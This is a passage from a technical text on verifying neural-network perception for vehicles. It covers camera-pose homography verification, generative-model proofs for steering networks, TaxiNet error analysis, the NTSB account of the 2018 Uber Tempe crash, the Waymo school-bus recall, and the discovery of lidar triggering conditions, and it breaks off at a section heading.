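In the steering study, the weather changed but the camera stayed at fixed poses. To cover other poses, a team has to add the camera's position and angle to the declared domain, which requires knowing the pixel values each pose produces.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Gariel and colleagues at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence worked this out for flat surfaces such as runways, road markings and traffic signs.

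### Why turning a camera differs from shifting a picture

Pixel balls are a poor model of camera movement, as they are of a shifted pen stroke. Earlier methods could also verify *affine* changes, which shift, rotate, stretch or shear a flat picture but keep parallel lines parallel. When a square sign is photographed at an angle, its top and bottom edges converge, which no affine change can reproduce.

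The paper's main example is *yaw*, a turn of the camera to the left or right. For each pixel in column *u* and row *v* of the new image, the method finds the point (*u*₀, *v*₀) of the original photograph that shows the same thing. Let *f* be the focal length in pixels and (*x*c, *y*c) the centre of the image. The ray that reaches column *u* makes an angle of arctan((*u* − *x*c)/*f*) with the camera's axis, and turning the camera by ψ adds ψ to it. This gives

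*u*₀ = *x*c + *f* × tan(ψ + arctan((*u* − *x*c)/*f*)),

*v*₀ = *y*c + *f* × (*v* − *y*c) / (*f* cos ψ − (*u* − *x*c) sin ψ).

Suppose an invented camera with images 32 pixels wide and a focal length of 28 pixels turns by 5°. The centre column then shows what was 2.4 columns to its right. The displacement is 3.3 columns at fifteen columns to the right of the centre and 3.0 at fifteen to the left. Vertical distances shrink by about 5% on the right and grow by about 4% on the left, so parallel edges converge.

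For movements that also change the camera's position, the same mapping is a matrix called a *homography*:

*H* = *K* (*R* − *t n*ᵀ/*d*) *K*⁻¹.

*K* contains the focal length and image centre, *R* is the camera's rotation, and *t* is its change of position. The vector *n* is the direction the flat surface faces, and *d* is the surface's distance from the camera. If the camera only turns, *t* is zero and *n* and *d* drop out of the formula, so the mapping holds for scenes of any shape.

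### From a pixel's curve to a sound bound

As the yaw angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve. In the paper's traffic sign example, one pixel goes from black to white to grey between 0° and 10°. The verifier cannot work with such a curve directly. It needs straight lines above and below that the curve never crosses, which is what makes a bound *sound*. Durand and colleagues extended an existing method for affine changes, which finds the lower lines as follows:

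1. Divide the range of angles into pieces, calculate the pixel's value at sample angles in each piece, and fit a straight line beneath the samples.
2. Work out a limit *L* on how much the gap between line and curve can change per degree. A function with such a limit is *Lipschitz-continuous*.
3. Between two samples, the line can exceed the curve by at most the average of its excess at the two ends plus *L*/2 times the distance between them. If this is more than 0.01 above the largest excess found so far, split the interval and repeat.
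4. Lower the line by the largest excess found plus 0.01.

If the line touches the curve at two samples 1° apart and *L* is 0.1 per degree, the line could be up to 0.05 too high between them. With samples an eighth of a degree apart, it could be at most about 0.006 too high, which is within the tolerance.

The guarantee depends on *L* being large enough. According to the paper's errata, the code originally omitted a term from *L*, which could have made the bounds unsound, but the team has since corrected it.

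The same procedure produces the upper lines. The verifier VENUS then checks whether the network's label would change for any image between the lines. Each pixel has its own pair of lines, so the set between them includes images that no camera movement could produce. A proof over this larger set covers all the real views, but a violation in it may not be a real view.

### Digits, small photographs and traffic signs

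Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP verification competition on 100 images per data set, varying one movement at a time. *Roll* tilts the camera sideways and *pitch* tilts it up or down. The table gives the percentage of images that the network labelled correctly and for which VENUS proved that the label stays the same throughout the range.

| Movement | Range | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
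|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The networks did best on roll and sideways movement. Under the paper's assumptions these are affine changes, which training often includes. For the digits, the verified share falls from 76% for a yaw range of 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°.

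The paper reports verified shares and timeouts but no counts of counterexamples. VENUS timed out on 178 of the 600 traffic sign problems. In the other 422, presumably either the network mislabelled the original photograph or VENUS found a violating image between the lines. Somebody would have to produce the actual view at that angle and run the network on it to turn such a violation into a counterexample.

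The zeros for traffic signs are also weak evidence about camera angles in particular because, according to the paper, earlier competition results had already shown that these networks lack robustness even to small changes in pixel values.

### A runway classifier at 10 centimetres and 1 degree

The team also trained a small network to detect whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue or abandon an approach. The images came from LARD, a data set of landing approaches, and were scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels. The network correctly classified 161 of 187 test images with a runway and 433 of 469 without one.

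Of the images that the network labelled correctly, the verifier certified only 16% under movements of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°. These ranges are tiny for an aircraft, which travels 10 cm in 2 milliseconds at 50 metres per second. The training included random rotations of up to 10° and random perspective distortions, but no method designed to make the network verifiable.

The second figure does not establish a 99% failure rate, because loose bounds could explain many of the missing certificates. In the invented 32-pixel camera, a yaw of 1° moves the centre of the picture by only half a pixel. If the network did change its answer after such a small shift, camera alignment would be an urgent item on a list of potential triggering conditions. Running the network on a hundred turned copies of each image would take little compute and could reveal real failures, but the paper does not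 report such a test.

### What the warped photograph leaves out

Durand and colleagues assume a flat surface, a lens with known distortion, and no object that blocks the view as the viewpoint changes. The last assumption is the most likely to hide a triggering condition. If the camera moves a metre sideways, a lamp post may block the sign. The homography moves every pixel as part of one surface, so it cannot represent the post moving across the sign, and a proof covering the whole metre would still succeed.

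A runway is nearly flat. The paper's formulas for changes of camera position assume that the flat surface is the ground, so sideways movement shears the image. An upright sign facing the camera would shift without shearing, so the positional results for signs are based on the wrong geometry, although the general formula could handle an upright surface.

A wrong lens setting is easier to deal with than a smear on the lens, which the formula doesn't include. The focal length is already in the formula, so a team could give it a range as well, though this would take more computation.

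Another omission arises even when the camera only turns. A real camera would then capture things beyond the edge of the original photograph, which might include a second sign or the sun. The method has to fill that gap artificially, for example with black or by mirroring the nearby pixels. The share of CIFAR-10 photographs verified under yaw of up to 2.5° ranged from 33% to 42%, depending on how the gap was filled.

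Second, warping a photograph moves its colours without changing them, but a real wet runway can reflect the sun into the camera at one angle and look dark at another. The trigger here is a camera angle inside the declared range, so an engineer could easily believe the proof had covered it.

A three-dimensional model of the scene removes some of these limits. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs, which software can learn from photographs. For a range of camera positions and angles, it computes the lowest and highest colour each pixel can take. Nearer blobs hide those behind them, so a lamp post can cover a sign if the post appears in the photographs.

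### Networks that generate camera images

Researchers can train a second network to produce images instead of deriving them from geometry. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two *latent variables*, extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. They joined the generator to the steering network, which reduced the verifier's input from 128 pixels to four numbers. This let them prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

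The training images came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway. To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can produce. A large distance shows that the generator fails to reproduce something in the training images, but the check cannot detect features missing from those images, such as unusual markings further down the runway.

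In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied a similar method, SEVIN, to steering in CARLA. They trained a network to compress each picture into eight latent variables and reconstruct it from them. For each kind of steering, such as a moderate turn in one direction, they enclosed the corresponding latent values in a region and checked whether every picture generated from that region produces that kind of steering.

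With unaltered pictures, both steering networks satisfied all five requirements. Parameshwaran and Wang then retrained the generator with pictures of altered brightness or with motion blur:

| Change to the pictures | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80 to 120% | 4 of 5 proved | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150% | Not reported | 3 of 5 |
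| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | Not reported | 5 of 5 |

These results look far better than those for the runway classifier, but Parameshwaran and Wang build the regions in a way that makes the question easier. They use only latent values within two standard deviations of the average for each kind of steering. This excludes the most unusual images, where a triggering condition is most likely to be. They then widen each region, but only by a small fixed margin.

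The paper's formal definition also groups images by the steering network's own output. If the network steered left at a right-hand bend, that image would join the "left" group, and steering left would count as correct. Elsewhere the paper describes the labels as steering commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, which would avoid the problem.

### Giving the latent variables a meaning

A range for an unnamed latent variable does not correspond to any range of weather or light. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, therefore remove latent variables. Their generator produces exactly one picture for each state of the vehicle, which makes the bounds much tighter but means that it cannot represent differences between pictures of the same place.

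Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead keep a few latent variables and tie each to a physical quantity. For emergency braking in CARLA, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. They divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. They proved that the car stops in time from 4,677 cells, whatever the sun's altitude and even if it jumps between images. They found failures in 3,498 cells and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them.

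The sun can have caused only a few of the failures. According to the study's figures, the car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so from about 32% of the starting conditions it would hit the obstacle even with perfect vision. These conditions account for most of the 3,498 cells.

An engineer can compare a range of sun altitudes with an operational design domain more easily than a range of unnamed numbers. But the generator learned from one simulated town and has no latent variable for rain, fog or a dirty lens. The result for a cell refers only to distance and speed, so a cell at 40 metres and 10 metres per second would still appear as "verified" on the chart even if the car's training had included no rain and the car failed in rain every time.

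Even on a clear day, a real picture almost never matches a generated one exactly, so the proof carries over to the real car only if the network responds to both in nearly the same way. Parameshwaran and Wang state this as an assumption and aim for a difference of about 1% of the steering output. Akinwande and colleagues compared their generator's pictures with simulator pictures held out of training. Their generator's pictures were closer to the simulator's than those of an earlier generator with 130 times as many parameters, but the typical error was still 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

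### From perception errors to leaving the taxiway

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can measure how often it errs and calculate how those errors affect the vehicle. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. For each true state, they counted how often TaxiNet reported each possible state. They combined these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion in a *Markov chain*, a model that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.

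TaxiNet's overall accuracy for heading fell from 91.25% in bright pictures to 53.87% in dark ones. With the aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, its estimate was right 964 times in bright pictures, and 44 times it wrongly reported that the aircraft was heading to one particular side. In dark pictures, it was right 499 times and made the same error 621 times.

The next table shows the effect over two periods of 20 steps each. An error means the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35° off its heading. The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight, and the figures are for the worst case that meets this condition.

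| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One set of counts for all pictures | 30.7% |

Watson and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities literally, because they analyse a simplified version of the system. The comparison is still useful because a team that had not thought to separate the images by light would have calculated 30.7% and had no way to tell that the system works fairly well in bright light and very badly in the dark.

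The method can also handle light that changes unpredictably. Suppose that an aircraft starting within a certain set of conditions has an error probability of at most ε in any period, bright or dark, and ends the period within the same set if it avoids error. The probability of an error over *k* periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For TaxiNet, the team showed that this holds with ε = 0.306, which limits the probability to 52% over two periods and 84% over five. With bright periods only, ε can be 0.01, and the limit over five periods is about 5%.

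Unlike a proof about images, this analysis covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so it could supply a factor for the risk bound of Putze and colleagues. But it relies on measured frequencies, and it draws a new perception error at every step, independently of the previous picture. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably cause one in the next.

### Where a new attribute comes from

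The researchers in these studies chose to examine camera angle, brightness, sun altitude and darkness. Watson and colleagues make this step explicit by having a domain expert first identify the environmental conditions and supply a data set for each. This choice is not derived mathematically. Verification can then find particular values of a chosen attribute at which the network fails. If "known" means "examined", a confirmed failure at 3° of yaw would move from area 3 to area 2, although the researchers already suspected that yaw might matter before the calculation.

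Unnamed latent variables could be an exception, because nobody decides in advance what they represent. Katz and colleagues mention skid marks as a kind of variation that pixel noise misses and a generator might capture. If a verifier found a failing image with skid marks in it, an engineer could notice them and add them to the list. This would be a discovery, but only of something already present in the training images. Akinwande and colleagues tie each latent variable to a physical quantity, which gives engineers ranges they can interpret but largely removes the possibility of such discoveries.

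None of these studies reports such a discovery. In each, the new attribute allowed a precise question about something people had already thought of. For the runway classifier, even that question remained unanswered for 84% of the images at 10 centimetres and 99% at 1 degree.

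## The 2018 Tempe crash: a condition missing from the specification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

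Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but its software design did not account for this. The crash is therefore a useful case for examining what a proof could have done about a condition the specification left out.

### From first detection to impact

The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The woman crossed where there was no crosswalk. Uber's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the collision but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

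The system combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to label each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Three of the rules that the NTSB describes mattered in the crash:

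- When an object's label changed, the system ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The system assumed it would stay where it was, and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The system could still predict a crossing path from the person's speed, but only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

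| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
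| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of the woman.

Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Its prediction was also wrong while the label stayed the same. The system labelled her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for the last second of that period it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Her positions and the lane widths imply that she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second, so she moved about 6 feet closer to the car's path while the prediction stayed the same.

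### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although no alert told her to. Uber had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

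After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the collision, the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. With deceleration limited to increasing by 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from the moment the system registered the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph.

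The XC90's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

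### Sorting the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. The investigators also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak supervision by the state of Arizona.

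The investigators did not use the categories of ISO 21448, whose preliminary version appeared only in 2019. Sorting the causes into those categories is therefore an interpretation of the findings.

The clearest *insufficiency of specification* is that the software assigned no goal to people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The rules for discarding an object's earlier positions, treating unknown objects as stationary, and braking are also insufficiencies of specification, because in each case the software did what its design required.

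The unstable labels, and the failure to recognise a person with a bicycle as a pedestrian, look like a *performance insufficiency*, though the investigators' account leaves some doubt. They attribute the wrong label to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage, but in another they say only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. If the location influenced the label, the specification also contributed to the misclassification. The risk of false alarms was also a performance insufficiency, and Uber's remedy, the one-second delay, created a new insufficiency of specification.

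The operator's phone use fits *indirect misuse*, like the driver's inattention in ISO's highway assistant example. The fit is imperfect because she was a paid test operator, not a customer. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars a few months earlier and rarely reviewed footage from its driver-facing cameras. None of the three categories covers these management failures. The pedestrian was not using the system, so her crossing counts as a triggering condition, not misuse.

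Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The scenario was already in area 2 if a scenario counts as known once it has been described. But if it must also have been examined, this crossing may still have been in area 3, because nobody seems to have established how the system would respond to a person walking a bicycle across the road.

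### A classifier proof that could have succeeded

Suppose the object classifier was a neural network and Uber had verified it before the crash. The declared domain might have been small regions around sensor recordings of cars, cyclists riding along a lane and pedestrians on crosswalks. A person would have checked each recording's label, and the verified property would have been local robustness around each recording.

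A verifier could have proved this for every recording. If none of the recordings showed a person pushing a bicycle across a road, the proofs would not have applied to the woman in Tempe. The team could have added such recordings, but the network would probably have mislabelled some of them, and an ordinary test would have revealed these errors without any proof.

Suppose instead that nobody had checked the labels and that the network labelled every person with a bicycle as "bicycle". Its labels would have been stable, but the car would still have been unsafe because the planning software predicted that bicycles would follow the lane.

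A stricter property could have exposed the perception failure if it had required the label "pedestrian" for the whole crossing and the declared domain had included people pushing bicycles across the road at any point. A car that met this requirement might have avoided the crash, since the system could have predicted the woman's path from her speed. But the proof would not have revealed that the planning software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

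### A property of the whole vehicle

To expose the planning failure, the property has to concern the car's motion. It could require that the car stop before reaching any person who starts to cross at least five seconds ahead of it, at any point on the route and at any walking speed up to 2 metres per second, whatever sequence of labels the classifier produces.

Simple arithmetic shows that Uber's design violated this property. If the system labels a person "other" throughout the crossing, it reacts only once the person is in the car's path. In Tempe, the woman first overlapped the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

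The test cars drove at up to 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second. Under Uber's limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car travels 25.9 metres and slows to 15.2 metres per second. Stopping from there takes another

15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres.

The total is 42.4 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. It would have to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it was due to reach her, but the rule for unknown objects allowed at most 1.5 seconds. Action suppression would then have used up another second.

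A car that slows without stopping may still miss a person, because the person has more time to walk clear. Volvo's system avoided most of the simulated collisions this way. The property requires more than avoiding a collision, so a violation does not always mean a crash. Even so, a verifier applied to a model of the planning software could have returned a crossing like the one in Tempe as a counterexample, without analysing any camera images.

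After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed action suppression and permitted hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Since the labelling had improved along with the planning rules, this result does not show whether the new rules alone would have prevented the crash.

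The vehicle-level property exposes the failure only because its domain includes people crossing at any point. An engineer who assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks could have restricted the domain to crosswalks, and a proof might then have succeeded for the same unsafe car.

### What writing the specification might have revealed

The best argument for formal verification in this case is that the engineer would have had to write down the restriction to crosswalks. The software left out midblock crossing simply by having no rule that gave pedestrians that goal. A formal property about pedestrians has to state which positions it covers. If it covers the whole road, the verifier can find the failure. If it covers only crosswalks, colleagues can see the restriction and challenge it, and the people who trained Uber's operators with crossing dummies would have had good reason to do so.

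A formal specification of path prediction also has to state whether an object's label may change while the system tracks the object and, if so, what happens to its earlier positions. A requirement in ordinary language, such as "the car shall yield to pedestrians", addresses neither point, and engineers can approve it without noticing that they understand it differently.

This argument is persuasive for Tempe because a pedestrian's position is hard to leave out of any formal description of a crossing. It is much less persuasive for mud on the lens, which the same description could easily omit. It fails for the pixel balls that verifiers most often check for camera networks. Pixel balls are defined without reference to pedestrians or roads, so writing one would not have led anybody to ask about crosswalks.

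Where the argument works, the team makes the discovery by drafting the property, not by proving it. A team could notice the missing pedestrians without ever running the verifier. The tool helps mainly by rejecting vague statements, which forces the team to make choices it might otherwise avoid.

We can only guess whether anyone at Uber would have acted on an objection. The company already had the relevant knowledge, but according to the NTSB it had no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

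### A recall over stopped school buses

In a more recent case, the developers had clearly provided for the scenario. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the driving software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

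The cars had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward.

The filing does not list triggering conditions, so it is unclear whether Waymo had listed this exact combination. The filing does show that Waymo had considered school buses beforehand, since the cars stopped for them and the priority features covered them. The hazard came from a conflict between two intended behaviours after a change to a third part of the software. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded.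 The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

In this case, the vehicle-level property requires no new concepts. A car that has stopped for a school bus must remain stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. Rechecking this property for every release might have caught the error before the software reached the road.

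The update did not end the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the adequacy of the remedy in November 2026, and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an earlier incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A proof about the driving software could easily miss this cause, because the case would fall outside the proof's declared domain if it assumed that remote workers answer correctly.

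## Lidar detection: finding triggering conditions that experts had not listed

Uber's test operators could have told the software team that people cross roads away from crosswalks. But if nobody in a company has thought of a condition, the first sign of it may be a recording in which the system fails for no obvious reason.

Teams normally start from a list of triggering conditions. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built one for a robot vehicle that brakes when its lidar detects an obstacle. They combined an annex of ISO 21448 with a British taxonomy of driving conditions, then discussed how each relevant entry could mislead the vehicle. Heavy fog, for example, could return lidar points that the software mistakes for an object. The list divides snow into light, medium and heavy, which adds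 values to an existing attribute rather than adding a new one.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues tried to find triggering conditions that experts had not listed. Their method, developed mainly at Bosch, searches recorded drives for scenes that the experts' model explains badly. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), describes the same study in more detail.

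### A diagram of listed causes

The test car had four lidar sensors on the corners of its roof and a neural network that detected other cars in their data. Experts drew a *Bayesian network* of the conditions they thought could make it miss one. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes. This one had seven variables:

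| Variable | Examples of states | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Yes, no | Occlusion, truncation, reflection |
| Occlusion (another object hides the car) | Fully visible, largely occluded | None |
| Truncation (the car is partly outside the field of view) | Yes, no | None |
| Reflection from the road | Yes, no | Road surface, illumination |
| Road surface | Wet, dry | Weather |
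| Illumination | Day, tunnel | Weather |
| Weather | Sunny, rainy | None |

Annotators had marked the cars in the recordings. Adee and colleagues compared the positions of these cars with the detections, and counted a marked car without a matching detection as missed. They then filled in the tables by counting:

P(missed, given the causes) = missed cars with those causes / all cars with those causes.

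If the detector missed 20 of 1,000 fully visible cars with no truncation or reflection, the table would give 0.02 for that combination.

The paper describes the data as about twenty thousand labelled instances, mostly from European highways, but its breakdown by road type lists about ten times as many, with 199,645 highway points and 863 urban ones. By that breakdown, only 0.4% of the data came from urban roads.

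### How the method picks out surprising scenes

The team randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this several times. For each test car, they looked up the probability that the learned table gave to what had actually happened. The *p-value* is the share of training cars whose outcomes were at least as improbable. Many cars have exactly the same probability, so the method calculates a range. With *M* training cars, of which *a* had a lower probability and *b* had the same one, the range runs from

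*a* / (*M* + 1) to (*a* + *b* + 1) / (*M* + 1).

In an invented example with 10,000 training cars, if *a* is 120 and *b* is 180, the range is 0.012 to 0.030. All of it lies below the team's 5% threshold, so the test car counts as one surprise. If *a* is 420 and *b* is 200, the range is 0.042 to 0.062. About 40% of that lies below the threshold, so the car counts as 0.4 of a surprise.

The method flags a scene if its cars' surprises add up to more than 5% of the number of cars. In a scene with 12 cars the limit is 0.6, so the first car alone would flag it, but the second alone would not. Even if the experts' diagram is right, the surprises are expected to average 5% of the number of cars, so some scenes will exceed the limit by chance.

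A surprising result can be a success, such as the detection of an almost completely hidden car. The method also does not flag failures that the tables already predict. If the detector misses most cars that are largely occluded, another such miss is unsurprising, even if it is dangerous.

On average the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine by hand.

### What the experts saw in the flagged scenes

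For missed detections, the experts examined 62 scenes. In 29 they could not identify a new condition and put the result down to chance. In the other 33 they proposed ten explanations, often several for one scene:

| Proposed explanation | Times named |
|---|---|
| Traffic density | 20 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 20 |
| Lane discretisation | 13 |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) | 11 |
| Error in the annotators' labels | 8 |
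| Context (highway or urban) | 7 |
| Cars loaded on a trailer | 5 |
| Another lane at a different height | 3 |
| Construction | 2 |
| Divider on the road | 1 |

Cars on a trailer are an example of an unlisted attribute. Experts might list cars, lorries and trailers without considering how a detector performs on cars stacked above the road.

Label errors are not triggering conditions, because the annotator made the mistake. They also appeared in *VISLIX* (2025), which describes a tool for examining the errors of camera networks. Experts who looked through groups of errors by a car detector named causes such as snow cover and tree branches, but one expert also found cars that the detector had recognised and the annotator had missed.

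Adee and colleagues tested only three of the ten explanations: traffic density, vehicle activity and context. They chose these partly because the data already had labels for them. The experts had left all three out of their diagram, but the people who labelled the data had already thought of them. Cars on trailers had no label, so that explanation remained untested. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the method can repair an incomplete model than that it can confirm a condition nobody had thought of.

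### The scores before and after

To test a proposed condition, the team added it to the diagram as a cause, relearned the tables and counted the flagged scenes. A lower count means the new diagram explains the data better. The paper gives the changes as percentages. The counts below come from applying those percentages to the numbers of scenes the experts examined, so they are only illustrative.

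| Change to the diagram | Change in score | Flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.52% | 62 to 47 | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | 121 to 61 | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.82% | 23 to 25 | Rejected |
| Context affects missed detections | −4.20% | 62 to 59 | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects missed detections | +29.02% | 62 to 80 | Rejected |
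| Truncation removed as a cause | +0.45% | 62 to 62 | Inconclusive |

The experts considered the result for context inconclusive because there was so little urban data. The rejection of vehicle activity is also uncertain, because adding a cause with four states spreads the same cars over more table entries, so each probability is estimated from fewer cars. That alone could produce more surprises, even if parked cars are harder to detect.

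Traffic density has the best support, but the experts got the idea from these recordings and tested it on new random splits of the same recordings. Cars from one drive can appear in both the training and test sets, which Adee acknowledges makes results look better than they are. Testing on a later drive would be fairer.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that dependence between frames can change the conclusions drawn from lidar tests. They asked whether a detector that keeps its share of wrong detections below a limit in one condition also does so in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, some detectors clearly exceeded the limit in rain or at far distance. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, no detector clearly exceeded a limit, but neither of their two public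 data sets had enough recordings to show that any limit was met.

Adding traffic density also changed the estimated effect of a condition already on the list. Dense traffic hides more cars and may affect detection in other ways too, so a simple comparison of hidden and visible cars mixes the two effects. Adee separates them by averaging over the traffic levels *t*:

P(missed, if occlusion is set to *o*) = Σ P(missed, given *o* and *t*) × P(*t*).

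Adjusting for traffic density weights each traffic level by how common it is overall instead of how common it is among hidden cars. In one patch of the area around the vehicle, this raised the estimated probability of missing a largely occluded car from 0.79 to 0.95. Under Adee's example acceptance limit of 0.8, a team that had overlooked traffic density would have wrongly accepted the detector there.

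The effect of traffic also depended on distance. Far from the vehicle, the detector missed more cars in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but close to the vehicle it missed fewer.

### What leaves no trace in the data

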